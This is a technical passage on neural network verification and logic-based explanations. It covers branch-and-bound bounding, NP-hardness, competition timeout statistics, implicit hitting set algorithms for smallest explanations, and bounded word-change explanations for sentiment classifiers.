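Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, both 0 in the original input and each free to move by up to ε = 1. It has two hidden units, and its margin is

2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The two ReLU outputs never add up to more than 2 in this box, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the prediction is safe. The verifier has to prove this using bounds.

A common way to bound an unstable ReLU is the *triangle relaxation*. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the verifier allows any output between ReLU(z) and the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. Here both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so each line is (z + 2)/2. Their sum is x1 + 2, which can reach 3. The margin bound is therefore −0.5, so the verifier has to split.

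| Subproblem | Lower bound on margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| whole box | −0.5 | split on x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 < 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | −0.5 | split on x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 < 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 | proved |

The first split settles only one half. In the other half, at the corner (1, 1), the first unit outputs exactly 2, but the relaxation still allows the second unit to output 1 when its true output is 0.

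Now suppose only x1 is free. Both pre-activations equal x1, and the first bound is already 0.5, so the verifier needs no split. Freeing x2 as well leaves the true lowest margin at 0.5 but raises the number of subproblems from one to five. A deletion loop that freed x1 and then x2 would get a proof both times, but the second would take much more work.

### Doubling and NP-completeness

If the bounds prove no subproblem early, k levels of splits produce 2^k subproblems. A network with 100 unstable ReLUs has up to 2^100 combinations of signs, about 10^30. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by proving large subproblems without splitting them further, but this gets harder as the search goes on. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) notes that splits deeper in the tree improve the bounds less.

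Faster hardware speeds up the search by a constant factor. The algorithm in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) splits each subproblem in a batch and bounds all the halves together. A batch of 1,024 can hold every subproblem at depth ten of the tree. If the number of subproblems doubles at each level, doubling the time limit lets the solver finish roughly one more level.

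No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) state in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, credit the hardness result to Katz and colleagues (2017) and Sälzer and Lange (2021). The problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists, and it is in NP because a list of signs for the unstable ReLUs reduces the query to linear programs, which a solver can check in polynomial time.

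To see why it is hard, consider 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The input is a logical formula made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, includes a set of such formulas written as networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each network has one hidden layer, with one unit per clause and two per variable. The following construction has the same size. Every variable is an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the network adds up two kinds of penalty:

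- For the clause "p or q or not r", the penalty is ReLU(r − p − q). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, it is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- For each variable p, the penalty is ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(p − 0.5), which is the distance from p to the nearer of 0 and 1.

The total penalty is 0 at a satisfying assignment. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the total is at least 1 at every input, because rounding the input to 0s and 1s leaves some clause false, with a penalty of 1, and moving back from the rounded point lowers that penalty by no more than the distance penalties add. If the classifier changes its prediction when the total falls below 0.5, and every variable starts at 0.5 and can move by up to 0.5, then the robustness query has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that settled every query in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT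 in polynomial time, which no one knows how to do.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that any particular query will time out. Four of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of the 3-SAT networks, which had up to 100 variables.

### Freed features make ReLUs unstable

Larger perturbation sets are harder mainly because they contain more unstable ReLUs. For a unit in the first layer the effect is easy to calculate. Let c be its pre-activation on the original input. A freed feature with weight w_i can move by up to ε, so it can change z by up to ε·|w_i|. If W is the sum of |w_i| over the freed features, then

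c − εW ≤ z ≤ c + εW

and the unit is unstable exactly when εW > |c|. The table gives the range of z for a unit with c = 0.7 and weights 1, −2, 0.5 and 1.5.

| Freed features | W | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.3 | −0.5 to 1.9 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.5 | 0.35 to 1.05 | 0 to 1.4 | −0.7 to 2.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 0.2 to 1.2 | −0.3 to 1.7 | −1.3 to 2.7 |

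At ε = 0.1 the unit is stable with all four features free. At ε = 0.2 it is stable with the first two free, only just stable with the first three, and unstable with all four. At ε = 0.4 two free features are enough to make it unstable.

The number of unstable units is only part of the problem, because the relaxation also gets looser for each of them. The gap between the upper line of the triangle and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the height of the line is

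−lu / (u − l)

With all four features free, this error is 0.3 × 1.7 / 2 = 0.255 at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.4 it is 1.3 × 2.7 / 4, or about 0.88, so doubling the radius more than triples the error. With l = c − εW and u = c + εW, the error is εW/2 − c²/(2εW), which grows with both the radius and the summed weights of the freed features. Units in later layers receive the loosened ranges as inputs, so their ranges also widen and more units become unstable.

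On an image, the number of freed pixels can matter more than the radius. Suppose a first-layer unit has 784 weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Early in a deletion loop, with ten pixels free, the unit's pre-activation can move by up to 0.05 in either direction. When the enumeration loop tests a candidate of ten pixels, the other 774 are free, so the pre-activation can move by up to 3.87, and few units would be stable over that range.

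Measurements support the emphasis on unstable units. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares two convolutional networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs, on handwritten digits with ε = 0.1. One had 121 possibly unstable ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per query. The other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with 48,064 ReLUs, of which 312 were possibly unstable, took 46 seconds. The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully explain query time, since the slowest network, at 312 seconds, had only 500 ReLUs, 298 of them possibly unstable. The solver could not rule out any competing classes beforehand on that network, but it ruled out between three and seven on average on the others.

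A VNN-COMP benchmark called ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, provides more direct evidence. It rewrites a network to make stable ReLUs unstable without changing the function the network computes. The property being verified stays the same but becomes harder to prove.

### Where the hardest queries lie

A larger radius doesn't always mean a longer search. In the network with two hidden units, the true lowest margin is 2.5 − 2ε, and the verifier's first bound is 2.5 − 3ε. Below ε = 0.83, the bound is positive and the verifier finishes at once. Above ε = 1.25, counterexamples exist. Between these values, the prediction is safe, but the verifier must split to prove it.

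When ε is just above 1.25, counterexamples exist but are hard to find by chance. At ε = 1.3, only about 2% of the points in the box change the prediction, compared with 22% at ε = 2. A gradient attack would easily find one when the network has only two inputs, but it can miss a small region of counterexamples when there are thousands of inputs and many layers. The verifier then has to keep splitting the problem until a subproblem exposes one.

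The competition includes a tool that makes this middle region visible. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, runs a gradient attack, then computes bounds, and never splits. Ladner and colleagues report its results beside those of α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier that won:

| Benchmark | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
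|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 35 | 38 | 0 | 139 |
| Certified training (images) | 11 | 11 | 0 | 27 |

The attack alone found nearly every counterexample that the full verifier found. Most proofs needed more than the simple bounds. The zeros make the difference look larger than it is, because the organisers of the two middle benchmarks had removed images that a standard bounding method could already verify. The table omits counterexamples that neither tool found.

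A minimal explanation falls in this difficult region almost by definition, because the verifier must prove that a perturbation set is safe when freeing any one more feature would admit a counterexample. Those counterexamples confirm that the explanation is minimal, but De Palma and colleagues warn that finding even one can be infeasible on networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs.

### What the best verifiers leave undecided

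VNN-COMP gives the best public measure of how often queries go undecided. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, which is one network with one property to check. The rules cap each benchmark's total time limit at six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this. In the main track, the limits averaged 141 seconds per instance, ranging from 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers to about 20 minutes for the largest image network. Verifiers run on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and α,β-CROWN used one with a 24 GB graphics card.

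These limits are short by earlier standards. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) allowed two hours for most properties, on a single processor core. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN to check simplified versions of networks, limits branch and bound to 45 seconds. Between 1% and 5% of its main instances timed out, depending on the dataset.

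The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for an undecided instance, and −150 for a wrong answer. The total for each benchmark is then scaled so that the best tool gets 100. Faster answers get no extra points as long as they arrive within the time limit. Because one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones, it is better for a tool to leave an instance undecided than to return an uncertain answer.

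In the main track, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of 3,373 instances correctly and one incorrectly. It left the other 208 (6.2%) undecided, a figure that includes crashes as well as timeouts. The runner-up, Vibecheck, left 7.9% undecided and had no wrong answers.

The average hides large differences. Nearly a third of all instances came from safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, and α,β-CROWN decided every one. Without them, its undecided share rises to 9.1%. Most of the undecided instances came from five image benchmarks:

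| Benchmark | Average limit per instance | Instances | Undecided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 20 s | 1,080 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 20 min | 18 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 100 s | 200 | 23 (12%) |
| CORA | 30 s | 180 | 28 (16%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 s | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Certified training | 6 min | 60 | 22 (37%) |
| Vision transformers | 100 s | 200 | 77 (39%) |

Network size does not predict these results well. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition at 138 million parameters, some of which let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, yet they account for more than a third of the undecided instances. Transformers contain nonlinear operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The organisers of the transformer benchmark also removed every image on which an attack or a simple bound succeeded, so almost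 all the remaining instances are difficult both to prove and to disprove.

One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer instances. The competition cannot confirm this, because it accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a counterexample, and the filtering had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT had ten answers marked incorrect on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that the transformer instances are easy.

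The certified-training benchmark better represents an unfiltered workload. Kaulen trained six image networks with a method meant to make their robustness provable, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) timed out. The rate was 14.3% for a wide network at a radius of 2/255 of the pixel range and 1.3% for a similar network at 8/255. A larger radius therefore doesn't always bring more timeouts, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the radius, because each network was trained for a different one.

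All of these queries vary a set of inputs chosen in advance, and most concern separate images. A deletion loop runs hundreds of queries on one image, and they get closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe as the loop proceeds. The competition figures therefore can't be used as timeout rates for explanations.

### Stopping hopeless queries early

A query that times out uses its whole time limit and returns no answer. The 2,994 timeouts in Kaulen's experiment took 832 hours of running time. If a verifier could detect such queries in advance, it could stop them sooner.

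Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) tested this idea in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*. They trained models to predict which runs would time out, based on numerical features of each verification instance, and the verifier stopped those runs early. This cut total running time by 64% on average, while the number of instances certified stayed comparable.

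Early stopping reduces the time spent on queries that would time out, but it doesn't settle any additional queries. It may also abandon a query that would have finished within the limit. That risk is tolerable in a deletion loop, where abandoning such a query adds at most one unnecessary feature, but not for candidates in the enumeration loop.

With the same saving, a deletion loop that timed out on every pixel of a 784-pixel image would take under 5 hours instead of 13, but the explanation would be no smaller. To get a smaller explanation, the verifier has to be able to decide the queries within the time limit. This can be done by choosing easier queries or by reusing work from earlier ones. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse combinations of ReLU signs that the verifier has already ruled out.

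## The smallest explanation of a small neural network

A search for explanations can run out of time even if every query is quick. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev and colleagues (2019) explained networks with at most 20 hidden neurons, small enough for a solver to decide a typical query in a fraction of a second. They computed minimal explanations for all of their datasets, but on images of handwritten digits they could not find any smallest explanations within an hour. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) credit this work with introducing logic-based explanations for neural networks.

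### Writing the network as constraints

Ignatiev and colleagues used two kinds of solver. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver looks for numbers, some of them integers, that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. A ReLU is not linear, so the encoding, which comes from Fischetti and Jo (2018), gives each hidden unit two extra variables. For a unit with pre-activation z and output y, these are a real number s and a switch d:

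```
z = y − s,   y ≥ 0,   s ≥ 0,   d is 0 or 1
if d = 1 then y ≤ 0
if d = 0 then s ≤ 0
```

The switch forces either y or s to be zero. If z = 2, the only solution is y = 2 and s = 0. If z = −3, the only solution is y = 0 and s = 3. In both cases y equals ReLU(z). A network with 20 hidden neurons has 20 switches, so the solver has at most about a million combinations to check.

A robustness query needs two groups of constraints in addition to the values of the fixed features. *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) gives both in full. The first keeps every feature between the lowest and highest values in its domain, and the second requires at least one other class to score at least as high as the original class. A freed pixel can therefore go from black to white, so an explanation usually has to fix more pixels than it would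 if each freed pixel could change only slightly.

Carvalho and colleagues also encode whole-number features as integers. If the solver could give such a feature a fractional value, a proof would still cover every input that can occur, but a counterexample might be an input that cannot. The deletion loop would then keep a feature it could have freed.

### The implicit hitting set loop

Ignatiev and colleagues compute minimal explanations with the deletion loop. For smallest explanations, they adapt Hyper, an algorithm that Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016), in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*, designed to find the cheapest set of hypotheses that accounts for an observation. Applied to a classifier, it becomes the *implicit hitting set loop*:

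```
to_hit ← empty list
repeat:
    H ← a set with the fewest features that hits every set in to_hit
    query the verifier on B(all features outside H)
    if proved: return H
    if counterexample x:
        add to to_hit the set of features in which x differs from v
```

Unlike the enumeration loop, this loop always tests a candidate with the fewest features, does not shrink its counterexamples, and stops at the first proof. It is "implicit" because the program never has the full list of sets to hit; it discovers them through failed tests. Hyper must also check that its hypotheses do not contradict the background knowledge, but this check is unnecessary for a classifier because the original input satisfies all the constraints.

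The 2019 paper relies on the earlier one to prove that the loop is correct, but a direct proof is short. Every set in the list can flip the prediction, so every sufficient set hits every set in the list, as in the proof of the duality.

Now suppose the verifier proves that a candidate H is sufficient. Every sufficient set hits the whole list, and no set that hits the whole list has fewer features than H, so H is a smallest explanation. The same argument works for weighted features if the loop picks the hitting set with the lowest total weight.

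The loop also must end if the verifier decides every query, because no candidate can fail twice and there are only 2^n candidates.

On the rule list with five features and the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the loop can finish in three queries:

| Round | Sets to hit | Candidate H | Outcome | Set added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | {} | counterexample (0, 1, 0, 2, 0) | {1, 3, 4, 5} |
| 2 | {1, 3, 4, 5} | {1} | counterexample (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | {2, 3} |
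| 3 | {1, 3, 4, 5}, {2, 3} | {3} | proved | |

This run was lucky in round 2, because {4} and {5} also hit the only set in the list. Testing either would have used a round on a feature that appears in no rule. Shrinking {1, 3, 4, 5} to {1, 3} would have ruled out both, but would have required extra queries.

The 2016 paper tests a compromise on its own abduction problems. A variant of Hyper tries to remove only a fifth of the elements of each new set, and it starts with 100 sets computed in advance. With half an hour per problem, the variant solved 321 of 847 unweighted problems, compared with 318 for the basic version.

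Another option is to add several sets that share no features. A candidate needs a separate feature for each set, so with five such sets it needs at least five features. *Exploiting Symmetries in MUS Computation (Extended version)* (2024) reports that this considerably speeds up the search for smallest unsatisfiable subsets, but warns that too many sets slow down the hitting set solver. Later work on sentiment classifiers obtains small sets from attacks that change only a few words.

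### Results on twelve small datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons on twelve datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository and the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks. The datasets have 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 samples, and every network reached at least 92% accuracy. They used CPLEX as the MILP solver and Yices2 as the SMT solver, since Yices2 had done best in a preliminary comparison of four. They ran the experiments on a laptop with a 4 GB memory limit.

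Each run had 1,800 seconds to explain every sample in a dataset, an average of 2.6 seconds per sample for a dataset with 691 samples and 11 seconds for one with 164. The table gives the results for CPLEX, with a dash for runs that did not explain every sample in time.

| Dataset (features) | Minimal: average size | Minimal: seconds, average (maximum) | Smallest: average size | Smallest: seconds, average (maximum) |
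|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer (9) | 5.15 | 0.20 (0.41) | 4.86 | 0.41 (1.81) |
| glass (9) | 7.82 | 0.15 (0.38) | 7.68 | 0.29 (2.48) |
| glass2 (9) | 5.20 | 0.15 (0.38) | 4.51 | 0.74 (2.21) |
| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 0.32 (0.60) | 7.89 | 5.14 (39.06) |
| cleveland (13) | 9.23 | 0.34 (1.02) | 8.92 | 2.03 (12.25) |
| heart-statlog (13) | 8.13 | 0.15 (0.38) | 7.09 | 1.01 (8.12) |
| australian (14) | 8.79 | 0.33 (1.43) | – | – |
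| voting (16) | 4.56 | 0.13 (0.37) | 3.46 | 0.25 (1.77) |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 0.06 (0.20) | 9.39 | 2.89 (22.23) |
| spect (22) | 7.31 | 0.07 (0.29) | 6.44 | 0.67 (10.73) |
| auto (25) | 19.99 | 0.36 (0.76) | – | – |
| backache (32) | 19.28 | 0.85 (2.75) | – | – |

On the nine datasets where both searches finished, a smallest explanation took 2 to 48 times as long to find as a minimal one and was 0.1 to 2 features shorter on average. The hepatitis data had both the largest reduction in length and the largest increase in time. Ignatiev and colleagues report that minimal explanations contain 60.5% of the features on average and smallest ones 52.6%, but the first figure covers all twelve datasets and the second only these nine. On the same nine, minimal explanations contain about 58%. The paper calls the overall advantage of smallest explanations questionable, and these numbers support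 that.

The three failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a run on a dataset with more samples than cleve could have failed at a lower average than the 5.14 seconds per sample at which the cleve run finished.

CPLEX completed twelve runs for minimal explanations and nine for smallest ones, while Yices2 completed eleven and seven. The paper's claim that CPLEX, the MILP solver, was consistently better is slightly too strong, because Yices2 found minimal explanations faster on average for heart-statlog and voting.

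Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their explanations with those of Shih, Choi and Darwiche for one member of the US House of Representatives, whose party a classifier had to predict from 16 votes. The smallest explanations of a Bayesian network classifier contained nine votes, whereas minimal explanations of four neural networks contained three to five. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better. But the two methods explained different classifiers, so the comparison shows only that fewer votes were enough to determine these networks' predictions for this one member.

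Minimal explanations take longer to compute as networks grow. Carvalho and colleagues ran the deletion loop with the same encoding on datasets with the same names, using two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The average time rose from 0.13 seconds in 2019 to 1.02 seconds for voting, from 0.07 to 2.64 for spect, and from 0.85 to 11.44 for backache. The networks and probably the computers differed, so the added layer may not account for the whole increase.

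### Handwritten digits

The digit images come from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images with 784 pixels each. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. With CPLEX, the deletion loop took 52.86 seconds on average to find a minimal explanation, or about 0.07 seconds for each of its 784 queries. Yices2 and the other SMT solvers found no explanation of any image within an hour, and no solver found a smallest explanation in that time.

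The minimal explanations were large, averaging 64% of the pixels, or about 500. Their shape depended on the order the loop tried to free pixels in. When it went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The resulting explanation is logically correct but gives a person little idea of why the image is a 1 or a 3. Ignatiev and colleagues got more readable results by freeing dark pixels first, or pixels far from the centre. Even then, the explanations of a 1 did not follow the shape of the digit. Some ways of writing a 3 cover all the pixels of a 1, so the explanation also has to fix pixels outside the 1 to rule out a 3.

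Gomes and colleagues repeated the deletion method on networks for all ten digits. It took 73 seconds per image with four layers of eight neurons, 263 seconds with four layers of ten, and 459 seconds with six layers of eight. These networks are still tiny, but explaining 1,000 images at 459 seconds each would take more than five days.

### Why the smallest explanation is harder

The deletion loop needs one query per feature. To find a smallest explanation, a program must instead decide whether there is a set of k features such that every input that agrees with v on those features gets class c. Questions of this form are in Σ2P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP. A solver for NP problems can check whether one set of features meets this condition, but the program still has to search through the sets. Ignatiev and colleagues cite results that finding a smallest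 explanation is hard for Σ2P.

The difficulty of finding a smallest explanation depends on the type of classifier. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is Σ2P-complete for multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network in these experiments. The problem is NP-complete for decision trees and solvable in polynomial time for a single perceptron, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold. A program can solve the perceptron case by ranking the features by importance and testing the top k.

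The implicit hitting set loop can take exponentially many rounds even when another method would be fast. Suppose a classifier has 20 yes-or-no features and keeps its prediction as long as at least ten of them keep their values. A single perceptron can compute this classifier. Any ten features form a smallest explanation, and the deletion loop finds one in 20 queries. The implicit hitting set loop first has to rule out every set of nine features. A counterexample must change at least eleven features, and a candidate of nine leaves exactly eleven free, so each counterexample rules out only one set of nine. There are 167,960 such sets, and each needs its own failed round.

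Something similar may explain the failure on MNIST. Nothing makes the solver change as few pixels as possible, and a counterexample that changes many pixels is easy to hit. Suppose every counterexample changed at least half of the pixels. Some pixel would then hit at least half of the sets in the list, another would hit at least half of the rest, and so on. At 0.07 seconds per query, the loop could run about 50,000 rounds in an hour, so 16 pixels would be enough to hit all the sets. If the smallest explanation had 17 pixels or more, the loop could not finish within the hour.

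### What remains when time runs out

If the deletion loop stops early, it still leaves a sufficient set. The implicit hitting set loop has none until it finishes, because all of its earlier candidates have failed and the current one is untested. It does give a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation, since every sufficient set must hit the sets in the list. After round 2 on the rule list, this bound is one feature. For the MNIST images, Ignatiev and colleagues report neither an explanation nor a lower bound from the hour of search.

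### One undecided query in a hitting set loop

Stopping between queries causes no further problems, but the standard theory doesn't cover a query that the verifier leaves undecided. *Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems* (2011) assumes an oracle that either confirms that a candidate hits every set or returns a set that the candidate misses, and a verifier with a time limit may do neither.

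Suppose the enumeration loop has found the contrastive explanations {1, 3} and {2, 3} of the rule list, and the verifier then times out on the candidate {3}. One way to avoid choosing {3} again is to treat the timeout as a failure and add all the other features, {1, 2, 4, 5}, as a set to hit. This set is valid only if changing those four features can flip the prediction. Because {3} is sufficient, changing them can't flip it, so the set is invalid.

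The program now has to hit {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. A hitting set with feature 3 also needs 1, 2, 4 or 5, and one without feature 3 needs both 1 and 2. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}. Each leaves three features free instead of four, so the verifier may well prove them all.

The program would then report five sets as minimal explanations, but only {1, 2} is one. It would miss {3}, and the other four sets would each contain a redundant feature. Features 4 and 5, which no rule uses, would each appear in one of the five sets, so their formal feature attribution scores would be 0.2 instead of zero. The loop for smallest explanations fails in the same way. It could return {3, 4} as a smallest explanation, and its lower bound of two features would be wrong.

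A set is *provable* here if the verifier proves its query within the time limit. Every provable set is sufficient, but {3} is sufficient and not provable. The five sets in the example are the minimal provable sets, not the minimal sufficient sets, so the list depends on what this verifier can prove in the time allowed. A longer time limit or a faster computer could change the list, even though the classifier stays the same.

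Provable sets can also break the duality theorem, which relies on a sufficient set staying sufficient when features are added. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) proves this kind of monotonicity for solvers that always decide, because adding constraints to a set that has no solution cannot create one. But the proof does not limit the solver's running time. Fixing another feature usually makes a query easier, but it can make the verifier split on different ReLUs and take longer.

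Suppose the verifier proves {3} but times out on {3, 4}. If a timeout counts as a failure, the features outside {3, 4}, namely {1, 2, 5}, become a set to hit. The provable set {3} does not hit it, so the minimal provable sets are no longer the minimal hitting sets of the sets to hit. A program that treated timeouts as flips while shrinking a counterexample could add {1, 2, 5} to the sets to hit, and it would then never test {3}.

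## Explanations of sentiment classifiers under bounded word changes

A sentiment classifier predicts whether a text, such as a film review or a tweet, expresses a positive or a negative opinion. Its features are words, so even a long review has far fewer features than an image of a digit. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) computes smallest explanations for neural networks of this kind. It limits how far words outside the explanation can move, and it uses adversarial attacks to find sets of words from which every explanation must include at least one. Even so, some of the searches took nearly two hours.

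### Why unbounded changes fail for text

A neural network computes with numbers, so the program first replaces each word with a vector, a short list of numbers. The table that assigns these vectors is called an embedding. La Malfa and colleagues used five numbers per word, so a ten-word text becomes 50 numbers. The five numbers for a word are always fixed or freed together. They trained the embeddings on the sentiment task, so words that push the prediction in the same direction tend to have vectors that are close together.

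In the digit experiments, a freed pixel could take any value from black to white, but a word's vector has no natural limits. If a freed word can move to any point in the five-dimensional space, it can usually outweigh all the fixed words, so the only sufficient set is the whole text, which is correct but useless as an explanation.

Limiting the changes helps only if the limit is tight. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation already contains all ten words if each freed word can move by up to 0.1.

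### Two perturbation sets for a word

La Malfa and colleagues define two regions in which a freed word w can move. Write e(w) for its vector:

```
ball(w) = all points at distance ε or less from e(w)
box(w)  = the smallest box that contains e(u)
          for w itself and each of its k nearest neighbours u
```

The first region is an ε-ball. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, the ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε. The second region is a box that runs from the nearest neighbours' lowest value to their highest in each of the five coordinates, so it is wider in coordinates where the neighbours vary more.

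The word must be included among its own neighbours. Otherwise the box might not contain the original vector, and freeing a word would no longer enlarge the perturbation set. With the word included, both regions satisfy the monotonicity that the hitting set methods require.

Most of the experiments use the box. La Malfa and colleagues found k easier to interpret and tune than ε, and their queries ran faster on boxes. A user can understand "the 25 nearest words" without knowing anything about the embedding, but needs to know how far apart the words are to interpret ε = 0.05.

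Both regions are continuous, but a vocabulary is a finite set of points. The box contains every neighbour, but also infinitely many points that match no word. For example, suppose each word is represented by two numbers, the word "good" has the two neighbours "fine" and "great", all other words stay fixed, and the margin at the point (a, b) is 1.5 − a − b.

| Point | Position | Margin |
|---|---|---|
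| good | (0, 0) | 1.5 |
| fine | (1, 0.2) | 0.3 |
| great | (0.2, 1) | 0.3 |
| corner of the box, no word | (1, 1) | −0.5 |

Neither replacement changes the prediction, so an explanation can leave out the word "good". But the box runs from 0 to 1 in both directions, so it includes the corner (1, 1), where the prediction changes. A complete verifier will correctly report a counterexample, so the explanation will have to keep "good".

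A proof over the box is therefore more useful than a counterexample in it, which may not match any combination of replacements. With k = 25 and ten freed words, one proof covers all 26^10 combinations, about 140 trillion texts. Any set of words sufficient for the box is also sufficient for the replacements, so the smallest explanation for the replacements has at most as many words as the smallest one for the box.

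An undecided query can also leave unnecessary words in an explanation. More time can remove them, but it can't shorten an explanation that the box has made too long, since the verifier has already answered the query correctly.

The convex hull of a set of points, the smallest convex region that contains them, would leave out the corner. For the three words it is a triangle whose lowest margin is 0.3, so a verifier could free "good". Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, say that researchers rarely use hulls because computing the hull of p points in m dimensions takes time that grows like p^(m/2), and because every verifier accepts boxes. For 26 words in five dimensions, p^(m/2) is about 3,400, so computing the hull would be feasible. La Malfa and colleagues prefer boxes because verifiers propagate bounds through a network more efficiently from them.

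### Small sets to hit

La Malfa and colleagues let the user assign a positive cost to each word. An *optimal robust explanation* is a sufficient set with the lowest total cost. If all words have the same cost, it is a smallest explanation under bounded word changes. It is always minimal, because removing a superfluous word would lower the total cost.

Their first algorithm is the implicit hitting set loop, which tests a minimum-weight set that hits all the counterexamples found so far. On its own it often failed to finish when ε or k was large. As with the digit images, a likely reason is that the verifier's counterexamples change too many features, here nearly every freed word.

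The rule list with five features illustrates this drawback. Its contrastive explanations for the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and its smallest explanation is {3}. Every counterexample in the left half of the table changes all the free features, while each one in the right half changes only two.

| Check | Candidate | Set added (all free features change) | Candidate | Set added (two features change) |
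|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {} | {1, 3} |
| 2 | {1} | {2, 3, 4, 5} | {1} | {2, 3} |
| 3 | {2} | {1, 3, 4, 5} | {3} | none, proved |
| 4 | {4} | {1, 2, 3, 5} | | |
| 5 | {5} | {1, 2, 3, 4} | | |
| 6 | {3} | none, proved | | |

With small sets the loop needs at most three checks. With large sets it can need six, because each failure rules out only the failed candidate and its subsets, so the loop may have to try each feature on its own before it finds the right one.

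The gap widens quickly with longer texts. If every counterexample changes all the free words and the smallest explanation has five words, the loop has to reject every set of up to four words before finding it. That takes 386 failed checks for a text of 10 words and 251,176 for a text of 50.

### Sparse attacks

La Malfa and colleagues therefore added a routine that looks for counterexamples with few changed words. The extended loop works as follows:

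```
to_hit ← empty list
repeat:
    H ← a cheapest set that hits every set in to_hit
    query the verifier on B(all words outside H)
    if proved: return H
    attack the network by changing a few words outside H
    for each successful attack:
        add the set of changed words to to_hit
```

The attack routine picks random groups of words of a given size. It moves their vectors with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every coordinate in the direction that increases the network's error. It keeps the result inside the perturbation set. If any attempt changes the prediction, the routine tries again with groups that are one word smaller. If none does, it keeps making random attempts until its budget runs out. La Malfa and colleagues took the idea from attacks on image and malware classifiers.

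These attacks cannot make the final answer wrong, because each successful one is a counterexample. If the attacks miss some small sets, the loop only takes longer. If they find nothing, the loop must use the verifier's counterexample, or it would choose the same candidate again.

Adding many sets at once also saves verifier queries. On the rule list, adding both {1, 3} and {2, 3} after the first failure leaves {3} as the only candidate with one feature, so the loop finishes in two checks.

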